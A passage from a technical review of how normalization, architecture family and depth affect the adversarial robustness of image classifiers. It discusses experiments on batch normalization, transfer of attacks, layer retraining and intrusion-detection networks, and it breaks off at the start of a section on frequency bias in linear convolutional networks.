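Benz and colleagues next trained ResNet-18s on datasets built with the 2019 methods. One was a random-label set, where non-robust features are almost the only useful signal.

The ResNet-18 without batch normalization never rose above 10% accuracy on ordinary test images, the same as guessing. The one with batch normalization also stayed there for about 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, before improving. Its LIGS rose during this period and fell sharply once its accuracy started to climb. The delay recurred with different random seeds. Benz and colleagues conclude that batch normalization is essential for learning non-robust features.

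The result may instead show that the network without normalization failed to learn anything. Robust features leak into random-label sets, and Goh's linear classifier reached 23.5% accuracy using them alone. A network that could learn robust features but not non-robust ones should therefore have scored above chance, but this network scored only 10%, which is chance level.

The training schedule makes this more plausible. Benz and colleagues trained for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 50 and 100. If the normalized network needed 25 epochs to get started, a network that trains more slowly might have needed more than 50, and by then its learning rate would have been too low. A search over learning rates and longer schedules could settle this.

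Another comparison suggests that normalization affects the loss surface beyond making training easier. Benz and colleagues trained ResNets on ordinary images with Fixup in place of batch normalization. These networks reached nearly the same clean accuracy but had higher LIGS. Training a Fixup network on the random-label set would be a fairer test of whether networks can learn non-robust features without normalization.

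### Images whose features point to different classes

A second dataset avoids the problem of a network that doesn't train. Benz and colleagues started with robustified images, which contain mainly robust features, and perturbed each one towards the class before its own. An image whose robust features indicate class t+1 therefore has non-robust features that indicate class t, and it is labelled t for training. Both kinds of feature predict the training label. On ordinary images, a network that relies on the non-robust features will give the correct class, while one that relies on the robust features will give the class before it. The design resembles the permuted set of Ilyas and colleagues, but that set was made from ordinary photographs, which already had non-robust features.

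With batch normalization, the ResNet-18 learned the robust features first. Within a few epochs, about 80% of its predictions matched the class that the robust features indicate. That share then fell sharply, while the share matching the non-robust features slowly rose and eventually overtook it. Without batch normalization, the network learned only the robust features throughout training. Benz and colleagues got similar results with the ordinary permuted set.

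This is stronger evidence than the random-label result, because the network without normalization clearly did learn. It shows that the two networks use different features when either robust or non-robust features would fit the labels. The result doesn't rule out that the unnormalized network can learn non-robust features, since it could fit the labels without them.

The two networks may also have trained at different speeds. Multiplying all the weights before a batch normalization layer by a constant leaves the layer's output almost unchanged, so a weight update of a given size can have a different effect in a normalized network. Training was therefore not equivalent even though both networks used a learning rate of 0.1, and the network without normalization might also have reached the later stage with a longer or faster run.

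Nakano's caveat about the 2019 plot also applies here. The perturbations came from a ResNet-50, a design that normally includes batch normalization, so they contain the non-robust features that such a network uses. An unnormalized network might learn different non-robust features more readily.

Benz and colleagues partly addressed this with one experiment. They trained VGG-16s with each kind of normalization and with none, and used image inversion to build a set of images from each network's features. They then tested the other trained networks on those images.

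| Source of the features | Accuracy of the other VGG-16s, standard training | Accuracy of the other VGG-16s, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 66–79% | 76–83% |
| Batch normalization | 46–59% | 79–85% |
| Instance normalization | 30–43% | 58–64% |

The network with batch normalization recognised 75.3% of the images made by inversion from the unnormalized network, but the unnormalized network recognised only 45.6% of the images made from the normalized one. This is consistent with the normalized network using many of the same features as the unnormalized one, plus some non-robust ones. However, inversion makes more visible changes for a less sensitive network, so it may exaggerate the difference.

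### The order of learning

The conflicting-features experiment suggests that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. LIGS also falls during standard training on ordinary images, as it would if non-robust features made up a growing share of what the network had learned.

Changes in attack transfer during training fit this order. Benz and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at different epochs and used each version to make adversarial examples, which they tested on five other networks. The examples transferred much better after the first few epochs, then gradually worse as training continued. If robust features are more widely shared between networks, attacks on an early version should transfer best.

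LIGS may also fall because the network is fitting wrong labels. That alone can make a network vulnerable late in training, as it did with Nakkiran's ResNet-18, and ordinary datasets also contain ambiguous and mislabelled images. The conflicting-features experiment is better evidence about the order in which networks learn the features, because it measures which class the network predicts instead of how curved its loss is. However, it relies on artificial images in which both kinds of feature fit the training labels.

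### Transfer from networks without normalization

If unnormalized networks rely more on robust features, perturbations that fool them should also fool other networks more often. Benz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with several iterative attacks. With the simplest attack, removing batch normalization from a ResNet-50 raised the average transfer rate to five other architectures from 69% to 89%. The rate for Inception-v3, the hardest target, rose from 34% to 72%. Removing batch normalization from a VGG-19 raised the average from 42% to 58%.

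Galloway and colleagues had already found a similar effect with VGG-11. Adversarial examples generated on a VGG-11 without batch normalization reduced the accuracy of an unnormalized VGG-19 to 47.9%, and that of a VGG-19 with batch normalization to 53.8%. When the VGG-11 had batch normalization, the accuracies were 64.4% and 58.7%. The unnormalized VGG-11 therefore produced more damaging examples for both targets. But each VGG-11 did more damage to the VGG-19 with the same normalization, so networks seem to share some weaknesses because they share a normalization method.

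These results agree better with Springer and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer well from slightly robust networks, than with Ilyas and colleagues, whose explanation of transfer by shared non-robust features they may seem to contradict. To fool a network that ignores the most fragile patterns, an attacker must change patterns that are somewhat harder to alter, and other networks may be more likely to use those. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s follow the same trend. One with an ℓ2 training budget of 3 had an average transfer rate of 97% to the same five architectures.

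The smoother loss of an unnormalized network could also explain the results. Its gradients change direction less from step to step, so an iterative attack may find a perturbation less closely fitted to one network's weights. This would improve transfer even if both networks used the same features. In either case, the transfer rates describe the perturbations a network produces and do not measure how well it resists attack.

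### Shifted batch statistics

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) argue in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that the vulnerability comes from the averages stored in batch normalization layers. A layer estimates μ and σ² from clean images, but an attack shifts the activations, so the stored values no longer fit and the layer normalizes its input incorrectly. This explanation does not refer to learned features.

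To test this, they replaced the stored values with the mean and variance of the attacked test batch, without retraining. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. In a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy under a weaker attack rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. The gain for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 53.7% to 57.6%.

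Some of the gain may come from changing the network after the attack. If the attacker computes perturbations using the stored averages, they are designed for a slightly different function from the one that uses the batch's own statistics. In a fair comparison, the attacker would recompute the perturbations for the changed network and account for the fact that each image's prediction now depends on the rest of the batch.

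Awais and colleagues predict that methods without stored averages should be more robust than batch normalization. Their PGD results fit this prediction, with a ResNet-20 reaching 30.1% accuracy with layer normalization, 29.0% with no normalization and 39.0% with Fixup, compared with 23.8% with batch normalization. The layer normalization result disagrees with Benz and colleagues, who found that a ResNet-50 with layer normalization was slightly less robust than one with batch normalization and far less robust than one with no normalization. The two studies used different networks, perturbation budgets and norms, and the unnormalized ResNet-20 trained poorly, reaching only 82.9% clean accuracy. The ranking also depends on the attack, since Fixup was less robust than batch normalization (17.9% compared with 23.7%) under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that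 causes an error.

Stale averages could add to the vulnerability of networks with batch normalization, but they cannot explain why instance, layer and group normalization reduced robustness in the experiments of Benz and colleagues, because those methods store no averages. Stale averages also do not explain why removing batch normalization changes which features a network learns from conflicting images, because each training step uses the current batch's statistics.

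Awais and colleagues also designed a replacement, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the batch's range instead of its standard deviation. It raised a ResNet-38's accuracy from 20.8% to 72.3% under PGD, but only from 12.7% to 29.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The difference between these gains suggests that much of the improvement under PGD comes from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

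### Amplification that requires no learned features

A normalization layer can make a network sensitive whatever the network has learned. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study this through the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that caused it. They prove that, for a network F with m batch-normalized layers, suitable weights exist for which

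$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \ge C\,e^{\gamma m}$$

where C and γ are positive constants (this γ is unrelated to the one that a layer learns). This holds even with linear activations and orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input, so the growth comes from normalization.

The proof compares two almost identical batches. In the first, one channel is an exact combination of the others. In the second, a tiny change makes that channel independent. Each layer rotates the activations and rescales every channel to the same length, which slightly enlarges the small independent part. After enough layers, this part is as large as everything else. The first batch has no independent part to enlarge, so the two outputs end up far apart.

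The theorem describes a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues measured ordinary random pairs of nearby inputs, the ratio barely changed as depth increased. The theorem also covers layers that compute their statistics from the current input batch, while a deployed network uses stored values. The theorem shows that extreme sensitivity is possible without learned features, but not that trained classifiers have it.

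One experiment tested a trained ResNet-56 with batch normalization for a related effect. CIFAR-10 images are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few simple row-and-column patterns describe most of each image. Noise that added new patterns reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise that only rescaled the existing ones. This fits the theory only loosely, because the proof concerns relations between channels across a batch, not between the rows and columns of one image. Any classifier might also tolerate noise that follows the structure of the image, so testing a matching network without batch normalization would show whether normalization is responsible.

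Deployed networks are subject to a simpler form of amplification. With stored statistics, the normalization layer multiplies each channel by γ/σ, which can be large. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how much the convolutions amplify their input may therefore achieve little if the normalization layers remain unrestricted. Removing those layers made the networks more robust, but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made training harder. The paper proposes keeping the layers and limiting γ.

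The position of the decision boundary could also affect robustness. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) found that longer training did not make networks with batch normalization more robust. The paper cites theory that ordinary ReLU networks tend towards the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest training examples, while batch-normalized ones tend towards an equal margin for all examples. An equal-margin boundary can pass closer to some examples even if both classifiers use the same features.

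### Adversarial training and normalization-free networks

In experiments by Benz and colleagues, batch normalization had no effect on the LIGS or robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on perturbed images alone. They consider this reasonable because adversarial training discards the non-robust features that normalization would otherwise favour. The explanation based on stored averages leads to a similar prediction, since the averages now come from perturbed images. Awais and colleagues found that switching to the test batch's statistics improved accuracy under PGD by 102% in relative terms after standard training, but by only 31% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also penalizes uninformative sensitivities like u, so the disappearance of the effect is compatible with all three explanations.

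Batch normalization causes trouble when the training data mix clean and perturbed images. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that leaving out the clean images improved the robustness of ImageNet networks with batch normalization by 18.3%. The paper suggests that clean and perturbed images have different activation statistics, which one set of averages cannot describe well.

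Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the batch normalization layers. They used a ResNet variant that standardizes its weights rather than its activations, and trained it on equal parts clean images and images with perturbations of 8/255.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack (two-attack version) |
|---|---|---|---|
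| Batch normalization, clean images only | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Batch normalization, mixed images | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| No normalization, mixed images | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

Clean accuracy rose most, by almost 15 points. Robust accuracy rose by 9 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack, so PGD probably overstates the gain. Instance normalization also avoids mixing statistics between images. Replacing batch normalization with it in a smaller ResNet-26 raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8%, while the normalization-free version reached 70.1%. Avoiding mixed statistics may therefore explain only part of the improvement, and the new way of standardizing weights may explain some of the rest.

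Normalization-free networks could also help resolve the uncertainty about the random-label experiment. They match the accuracy of ordinary ResNets after standard training, so if one failed to learn from non-robust features, poor optimization would be less likely to be the reason. Benz and colleagues mention these networks as a subject for future work, but did not train one on their relabelled images.

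## Architecture family against depth in trained classifiers

Besides studying normalization, researchers have compared whole families of trained image classifiers, such as VGG and ResNet, to test whether a network's family matters more than its depth or size. Most of these comparisons measure vulnerability to attack, which is only indirect evidence of what a network has learned.

### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

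In an early large comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet (small networks for phones) and NASNet (a design found by automated search).

Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, they looked for the smallest perturbation that made each network predict a chosen wrong class. They used three measures, on up to 1,000 images:

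- the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, using a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method
- its ℓ2 length, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, divided by the number of pixels because the networks take images of different sizes
- the CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation needed, without running an attack.

Networks in the same family had similar robustness despite their different depths and sizes, so Su and colleagues concluded that family matters more than size. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust, while MobileNet-0.50-160, with about 1.5 million, was more vulnerable on every measure. Larger networks were not always more robust, however, since NASNet has 88.9 million parameters and was much easier to attack than AlexNet.

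Among the ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks, the deeper ones needed slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations. But these networks differ in more than depth. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 has wider layers than DenseNet-121, and the later Inception networks use redesigned modules.

Su and colleagues also argued that robustness falls as accuracy rises. They fitted a curve to six networks on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust:

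$$\text{smallest } \ell_\infty \text{ perturbation} \approx 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 0.062$$

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy), 0.026 for VGG-16 (71.5%), 0.018 for ResNet-152 (77.8%) and 0.011 for NASNet (82.7%). Halving the error rate lowers the result by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02.

However, a curve through such a frontier has to slope downwards, because a network that is both less accurate and less robust than another is not on the frontier. The fit describes the best combinations among these 18 networks and does not show that accuracy causes vulnerability. MobileNet-0.50-160 was one of the most vulnerable networks, yet it is only slightly more accurate than AlexNet (59.1% vs. 56.9%), so something besides accuracy probably explains the difference in their vulnerability.

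### Other differences between the 18 networks

Su and colleagues downloaded a trained AlexNet from one source, the DenseNets from another and the rest of their networks from a third. These sources may have used different training recipes, so a difference between AlexNet and ResNet could come from their training.

Input size varied too. NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide and AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide, so an attacker can change about twice as many values in NASNet's input. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, a smaller change to each value should then be enough. Input size can't explain MobileNet-0.50-160's weakness, though, because its images are only 160 pixels wide. (Su and colleagues list 160 as its number of layers, but the number in the name is the image width.)

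Dividing the ℓ2 length by the number of pixels doesn't solve this problem. If a perturbation changes each of n values by the same amount, its length grows with √n. Dividing by n makes the result shrink as images get larger, so networks with large inputs look more vulnerable than they are.

Clean accuracy could also distort the comparison. Su and colleagues tested each network only on images it classified correctly, so a weak network would be tested mostly on easy images. This is probably not a serious problem, because they found the same trends when they repeated the test on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

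The strength of the attack is harder to rule out. Like robust accuracy, the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds is only an upper bound on the true value, so a network can look robust because the attack works badly on it. For example, the Carlini–Wagner attack can be set to require that the wrong class win by a fixed margin. With a margin of 40, it almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, one of the easiest networks to fool. Networks produce class scores on different scales, which makes the same margin harder to reach in some than in others, so Su and colleagues rejected this success rate as a measure of robustness.

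Su and colleagues also tested each network's adversarial examples on the other 17. Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best, while those from most other networks worked mainly within their own family. Under one attack, close to 100% of examples transferred between ResNets of different depths. VGG-16's examples often fooled Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's rarely fooled VGG. These results agree with the 2019 plot, where ResNet-50's perturbations seldom fooled VGG, and with Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust networks produce attacks that transfer well. However, Benz and colleagues found ResNet-50 a better source of transferable attacks than VGG-19, with or without batch normalization. Su and colleagues noted that the family whose examples transfer best can change with the attack.

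### Families after the same training

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) removed most of the differences in training. They trained 49 architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with the same image augmentation, batch size and type of learning-rate schedule. The convolutional networks all used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but the transformers used the AdamW optimizer because SGD does not train them reliably. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that a network still gets right under attack, so a network doesn't score higher just for being more accurate.

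Large differences between families remained. A Wide ResNet-101 and a RepVGG-B3 have almost the same clean accuracy and parameter count. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, the Wide ResNet kept 36.6% of its correct answers and the RepVGG kept 23.7%. The figures were 9.6% and 4.1% when an image counted only if the network resisted every attack at the smallest budgets.

RepVGG, a modern descendant of VGG, also has skip connections during training and merges them into its filters afterwards, so the Wide ResNet's greater robustness can't be credited simply to having skip connections. The comparison shows that two networks of equal size and accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but it doesn't show which part of the design is responsible.

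The claim that size matters little was less well supported. In most families, including the ResNets, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust, so there was usually no trade-off within a family like the one Su and colleagues described between accuracy and robustness. Larger versions of the lightweight MobileNets and ShuffleNets were not consistently more robust. Larger EfficientNets were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations but less robust to ℓ∞ ones, possibly because they also take larger images.

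To study smaller design choices, Tang and colleagues used three "supernets", large networks trained so that many smaller networks inside them also work as classifiers. For each choice, they kept the other factors fixed and sampled 50 networks from each supernet.

| Change | Effect on adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| More layers in the last stage | Higher in all three supernets |
| More layers in other stages, or in total | No clear relationship |
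| Larger input images | Lower in all three supernets |
| Larger kernels, added up over all stages | Higher |
| Larger kernels in one particular stage | No apparent correlation |

These results come closer to isolating depth, but networks from one supernet share weights. A shallow version may do worse because joint training gave it poor weights, so retraining some of these networks separately would be useful.

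Using the same training recipe for every architecture also favors some over others. When Tang and colleagues trained a MobileNetV3 with AdamW instead of SGD, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from 11.4% to 21.6%, and its clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.6%. The same switch made ResNet and RegNetX, another convolutional network, less robust in most tests. The MobileNet's gain is nearly as large as the gap between the Wide ResNet and the RepVGG, so a different shared recipe could produce a different ranking.

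The ranking can also change with the perturbation budget. DeiT, a family of vision transformers, was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt family under PGD attacks at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

The benchmark supports the general claim that architecture family matters. Its 49 architectures do not include AlexNet, the original VGG or Inception, so it doesn't test whether AlexNet would remain the most robust network after equal training.

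### VGG and ResNet change places

The ranking of two networks can also depend on the dataset. The table shows how much accuracy VGG-16 and ResNet-50 kept under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 in experiments by Benz and colleagues.

| Network | CIFAR-10, with batch normalization | CIFAR-10, without | ImageNet, with batch normalization | ImageNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28.61% | 34.02% | 6.04% | 15.55% |
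| ResNet-50 | 9.15% | 29.24% | 19.50% | 28.00% |

With batch normalization, VGG-16 kept about three times as much accuracy as ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but less than a third as much on ImageNet. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the reversal, since ResNet-50 was two to three points more accurate on both datasets. The ranking also reversed under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It reversed without batch normalization too, although VGG-16's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 19 points to 5.

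At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, VGG-16 with batch normalization was still ahead on CIFAR-10 (56.05% to 36.37%). On ImageNet, both networks had almost no accuracy left (0.55% to 0.53%), so the test could not rank them. The budget is much harsher on ImageNet, where changing all 150,528 input values by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, six times the ℓ2 budget in the table. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 1/255 gives a length of only 0.22.

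The ImageNet results don't fit well with Nakano's suggestion that VGG works for style transfer because it captures fewer non-robust features. Style transfer normally uses networks trained on ImageNet, where even the original VGG-16, without batch normalization, was less robust to small ℓ2 perturbations than a standard ResNet-50 (15.55% versus 19.50%). VGG's greater robustness on CIFAR-10 does fit the suggestion.

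Su and colleagues had ranked VGG and ResNet the other way round on ImageNet. They placed VGG-16 on the frontier of accuracy and robustness, and ResNet-50 is more accurate, so VGG-16 must have been at least as robust by their measures. Part of the disagreement may come from how they adjusted ℓ2 lengths for image size. Their ResNets take images 299 pixels wide and their VGGs take images 224 wide, so dividing by the number of pixels favours VGG.

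The reason the ranking reverses between datasets is unclear. The two datasets may contain different non-robust features, and each architecture may learn some kinds more easily than others. A network called "ResNet-50" may also have a noticeably different design on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 shrinks its input to a quarter of its width before the first residual block, which would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 8×8, so researchers often change the first layers for small images. They often simplify VGG's fully connected layers as well.

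### Changing the depth within a family

The same experiments include pairs of networks from the same family with different depths. Benz and colleagues reported these results to show the effect of batch normalization, but the results can also be used to compare depths. The attack is again PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

| Shallower and deeper network | Dataset | Robust accuracy, with batch normalization | Robust accuracy, without |
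|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, VGG-16 | SVHN | 51.22%, 52.90% | 63.91%, 62.24% |
| VGG-11, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 39.31%, 28.61% | 51.30%, 34.02% |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 | ImageNet | 6.04%, 6.94% | 15.55%, 16.52% |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16.79%, 19.50% | 30.44%, 28.00% |

Only the VGGs on CIFAR-10 show a large effect: the network with five more layers scores 11 points lower with batch normalization and 17 points lower without it. The other differences are under three points and go in both directions. These results are weak evidence that depth in general makes a network vulnerable, although the effect on CIFAR-10 is too large to ignore. The ResNet comparison also doesn't isolate depth, because ResNet-50 uses a different type of residual block from ResNet-18.

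Benz and colleagues then varied depth and width separately and tracked LIGS, their gradient-based proxy for feature robustness, during standard training. LIGS fell slightly with more depth and rose slightly with more width. It showed no visible difference between ReLU and leaky ReLU, which outputs small negative values where ReLU outputs zero. If LIGS reflects the mix of robust and non-robust features, depth changes that mix much less than normalization does. But LIGS measures the curvature of the loss, and depth could add non-robust features without increasing that curvature much.

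Batch normalization makes training more stable, and they wanted to know whether stable training by itself pushes a network towards non-robust features. To test this, they removed skip connections, which also stabilize training. Removing them barely changed LIGS in a ResNet-20. In a ResNet-56, it made a large difference early in training but little by the end. Stable training therefore doesn't necessarily lower LIGS.

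The pattern resembles the results from style transfer, where skip connections had a very large effect in networks with random weights, but trained ResNets were only somewhat worse than trained VGGs. The two measures are very different, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Still, the LIGS result is evidence against skip connections being the reason for VGG's position in the 2019 plot, since that plot compares fully trained networks. A more direct test would train ResNets with and without skip connections on the permuted set.

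### Retraining selected layers

Depth can also mean a layer's position in a network. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, asked which layers have to change to make a vulnerable network robust. They used VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all with batch normalization, and divided each into six modules at the points where it shrinks its feature maps. The experiment has four steps:

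1. Train the whole network, using either standard or adversarial training.
2. Choose a cut-off point, and reset all the modules before it (or all those after it) to random weights.
3. Retrain the reset modules with the other kind of training, keeping the remaining modules fixed.
4. Measure accuracy on clean images and under 200-step PGD.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255, the networks were robust only if the most recent training of their early modules was adversarial. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of a standard network did not make it robust. Standard retraining of only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network destroyed its robustness but had little effect on its clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the retraining cut-off through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the robustness gained from adversarial retraining increased over the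 first seven layers and then levelled off.

They also tried every combination of modules in the ResNet-18, but no mixture of early and late ones worked better, and the early modules remained essential. On larger images, the important region extended further into the network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the middle modules also contributed a lot.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that susceptibility lies mainly in the early layers, which extract simple patterns such as edges and textures. This could explain why adding layers often has little effect, if most of the added layers come after these early ones. It could also explain why, in the study by Hwang and colleagues, the stem (a network's first few layers) seemed to affect which networks share weaknesses.

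However, the experiment shows which layers can be adversarially trained to make the network robust, and these need not be the layers that make it vulnerable. Suppose a late layer amplifies one faint pattern a hundredfold. Adversarial training of the early layers can solve the problem by removing that pattern before it reaches the late layer, even though the late layer causes most of the vulnerability. Adversarial training of the late layers alone can fail because the early layers have already mixed the perturbation with information that the late layers need.

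This distinction may help reconcile the result with the robust early layers that Ilyas and colleagues found in VGG-16. Even if most of VGG's vulnerability arises in its later layers, adversarial training could still fix it by changing the early ones.

A separate test suggests that training creates at least some of the vulnerability in early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel took a trained, standard ResNet-50 and reset individual layers to random weights without retraining. Resetting early layers tended to make the network more robust on CIFAR-10. These layers may have learned non-robust features, but the result would also fit a learned sensitivity that carries no information about the label.

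Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the activations that clean and perturbed images produce in a ResNet-50. In the standard network, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In the adversarially trained network, the two groups overlapped closely. They infer that attacks on standard networks produce new patterns of activation instead of imitating those of another class.

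That inference seems to contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an attack adds non-robust features that natural images of another class also contain. But a strong attack can push such a feature far beyond its natural level. If a texture raises an activation from 0 to 1 in ordinary cat images, an attack might raise it to 10, and the result would look unlike any natural image even though natural images contain the feature. The plots also compress hundreds of dimensions into two, which can exaggerate the separation between groups.

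### Fully connected networks for intrusion detection

The clearest reports that depth increases vulnerability come from outside image classification. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five fully connected networks, with one to five hidden layers, to distinguish malicious from harmless network traffic using 78 measurements of each connection. They attacked the networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method and ran the same comparison on MNIST's handwritten digits. The table shows the results at a budget of 0.1, which for the traffic data is a tenth of each measurement's standard deviation.

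| Hidden layers | Malicious traffic detected, clean | Malicious traffic detected, under attack | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

On traffic data, the deeper networks generally detected fewer attacks, and the deepest detected none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, by elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), extends the work to about 2,200 configurations, with up to 123 input measurements and two iterative attacks, one of which was PGD. Averaged over these conditions, the attack success rate rose steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to five. It also rose as the number of inputs increased from 30 to 123.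 The rate was lower with ReLU than with two other activation functions.

This is weak evidence about convolutional networks, because the networks tested have no convolutions, pooling or skip connections, and a traffic record has no equivalent of the neighbouring pixels that make up a texture or an edge. The comparison also doesn't isolate depth, because the deeper networks have wider layers too. With 78 inputs, the network with one hidden layer has about 5,000 weights and the one with five has about 153,000.

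The MNIST results are also a direct counterexample, since every deeper network kept more accuracy under the strongest attack than the network with one hidden layer. But the clean accuracies are far below the 98% that Galloway and colleagues reached with a small fully connected network, and a one-step attack may work less well on deeper networks. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that depth can make little difference on images, which have so many inputs that even a shallow network is easy to attack. Their five networks still show that an effect of depth on one kind of data need not carry over to another.

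### Searching for robust designs

Another way to test the influence of architecture is to search automatically for a design that is robust after standard training. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) did this on CIFAR-10 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a convolutional network's layers and connections and keeps the best candidate. They used no adversarial training during the search, so the candidates' robustness could not come from it.

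The program scores each candidate by its clean accuracy C and by A, the share of correctly classified images that survive an attack:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \cdot A}{C+\beta^2 A}$$

A larger β gives more weight to clean accuracy. The score is low if either C or A is close to zero, but a useless network can still outscore a useful one. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right 10% of the time, and no perturbation can change its answer, so C is 0.1 and A is 1. With β = 1, it scores 0.18, while a network with 90% clean accuracy that resists 5% of attacks scores 0.09. Valentim and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, and now penalize any network that assigns more than 90% of the images to one class.

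During the search, the best design reached 87% clean accuracy and 33% accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method. Longer standard training raised these figures to 93% and 47%. The design also resisted ℓ2 perturbations, although the search had used only ℓ∞ ones.

The choice of attack makes this result hard to interpret. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step attack can overestimate robustness. They chose it partly for speed and partly because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving the search no useful differences to select on. But if a stronger attack would have defeated every candidate, the search may have found networks that resist one particular attack rather than ones with more robust features.

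Batch normalization made the loss more curved, which raised accuracy under the same one-step attack but not under PGD. An evolutionary search could also raise one-step accuracy by favouring curved losses. The improvement with longer training would fit this, since Benz and colleagues found that LIGS falls as standard training continues. Measuring the evolved network's LIGS and its accuracy under PGD after standard training would help test this explanation. The design reached about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training, but that result reflects the training as well as the architecture.

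Jung and colleagues (2023) took a more systematic approach, which Valentim and colleagues describe as closer to a standard test. They measured the robustness to ℓ∞ attacks of each network in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small image classifiers that other researchers had already trained with standard methods. The networks share an overall layout and differ in the design of a small block, or cell, that repeats throughout the network. Each cell combines operations from a short, fixed list, so researchers can compare many designs without changing the training recipe or the rest of the network. Because the layout is fixed, the collection is better suited to studying connections within a block than to comparing total depth or whole families such as VGG and ResNet.

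## How depth and kernel size select frequencies in linear convolutional networks

Researchers can rarely change depth alone in trained classifiers, and its measured effects on robustness were mostly small and inconsistent. Linear networks allow a cleaner comparison because extra layers don't let them represent any new classifier. They have no activation functions between layers, so the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the pixels. If a deeper linear network still learns different features from the same images, the reason must be how depth affects training.

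### Images as sums of waves

Any image is a sum of waves, or Fourier components, which are striped patterns of light and dark. Low-frequency components have broad stripes and describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High-frequency components have stripes as narrow as one pixel and describe fine texture and sharp edges. For a row of D pixels x[0], …, x[D−1], the Fourier coefficient of component d is

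$$\hat{x}[d] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{p=0}^{D-1} x[p]\,e^{-2\pi i p d/D}$$

The size of this complex number gives the component's strength, and its angle gives the position of the stripes. The row 1, 1, 1, 1 contains only the lowest frequency, and the row 1, −1, 1, −1 contains only the highest.

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel. The same transform turns these weights, β, into one weight per component, β̂, and a component whose weight is zero has no effect on the classifier's output. Suppose a broad stripe and a fine stripe both differ between cats and dogs. A classifier could separate the training images using either stripe or both. When a network has more weights than training images, infinitely many solutions can fit the labels perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches. Researchers call the procedure's tendency to reach certain solutions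 implicit bias.

### Why depth favours fewer frequencies

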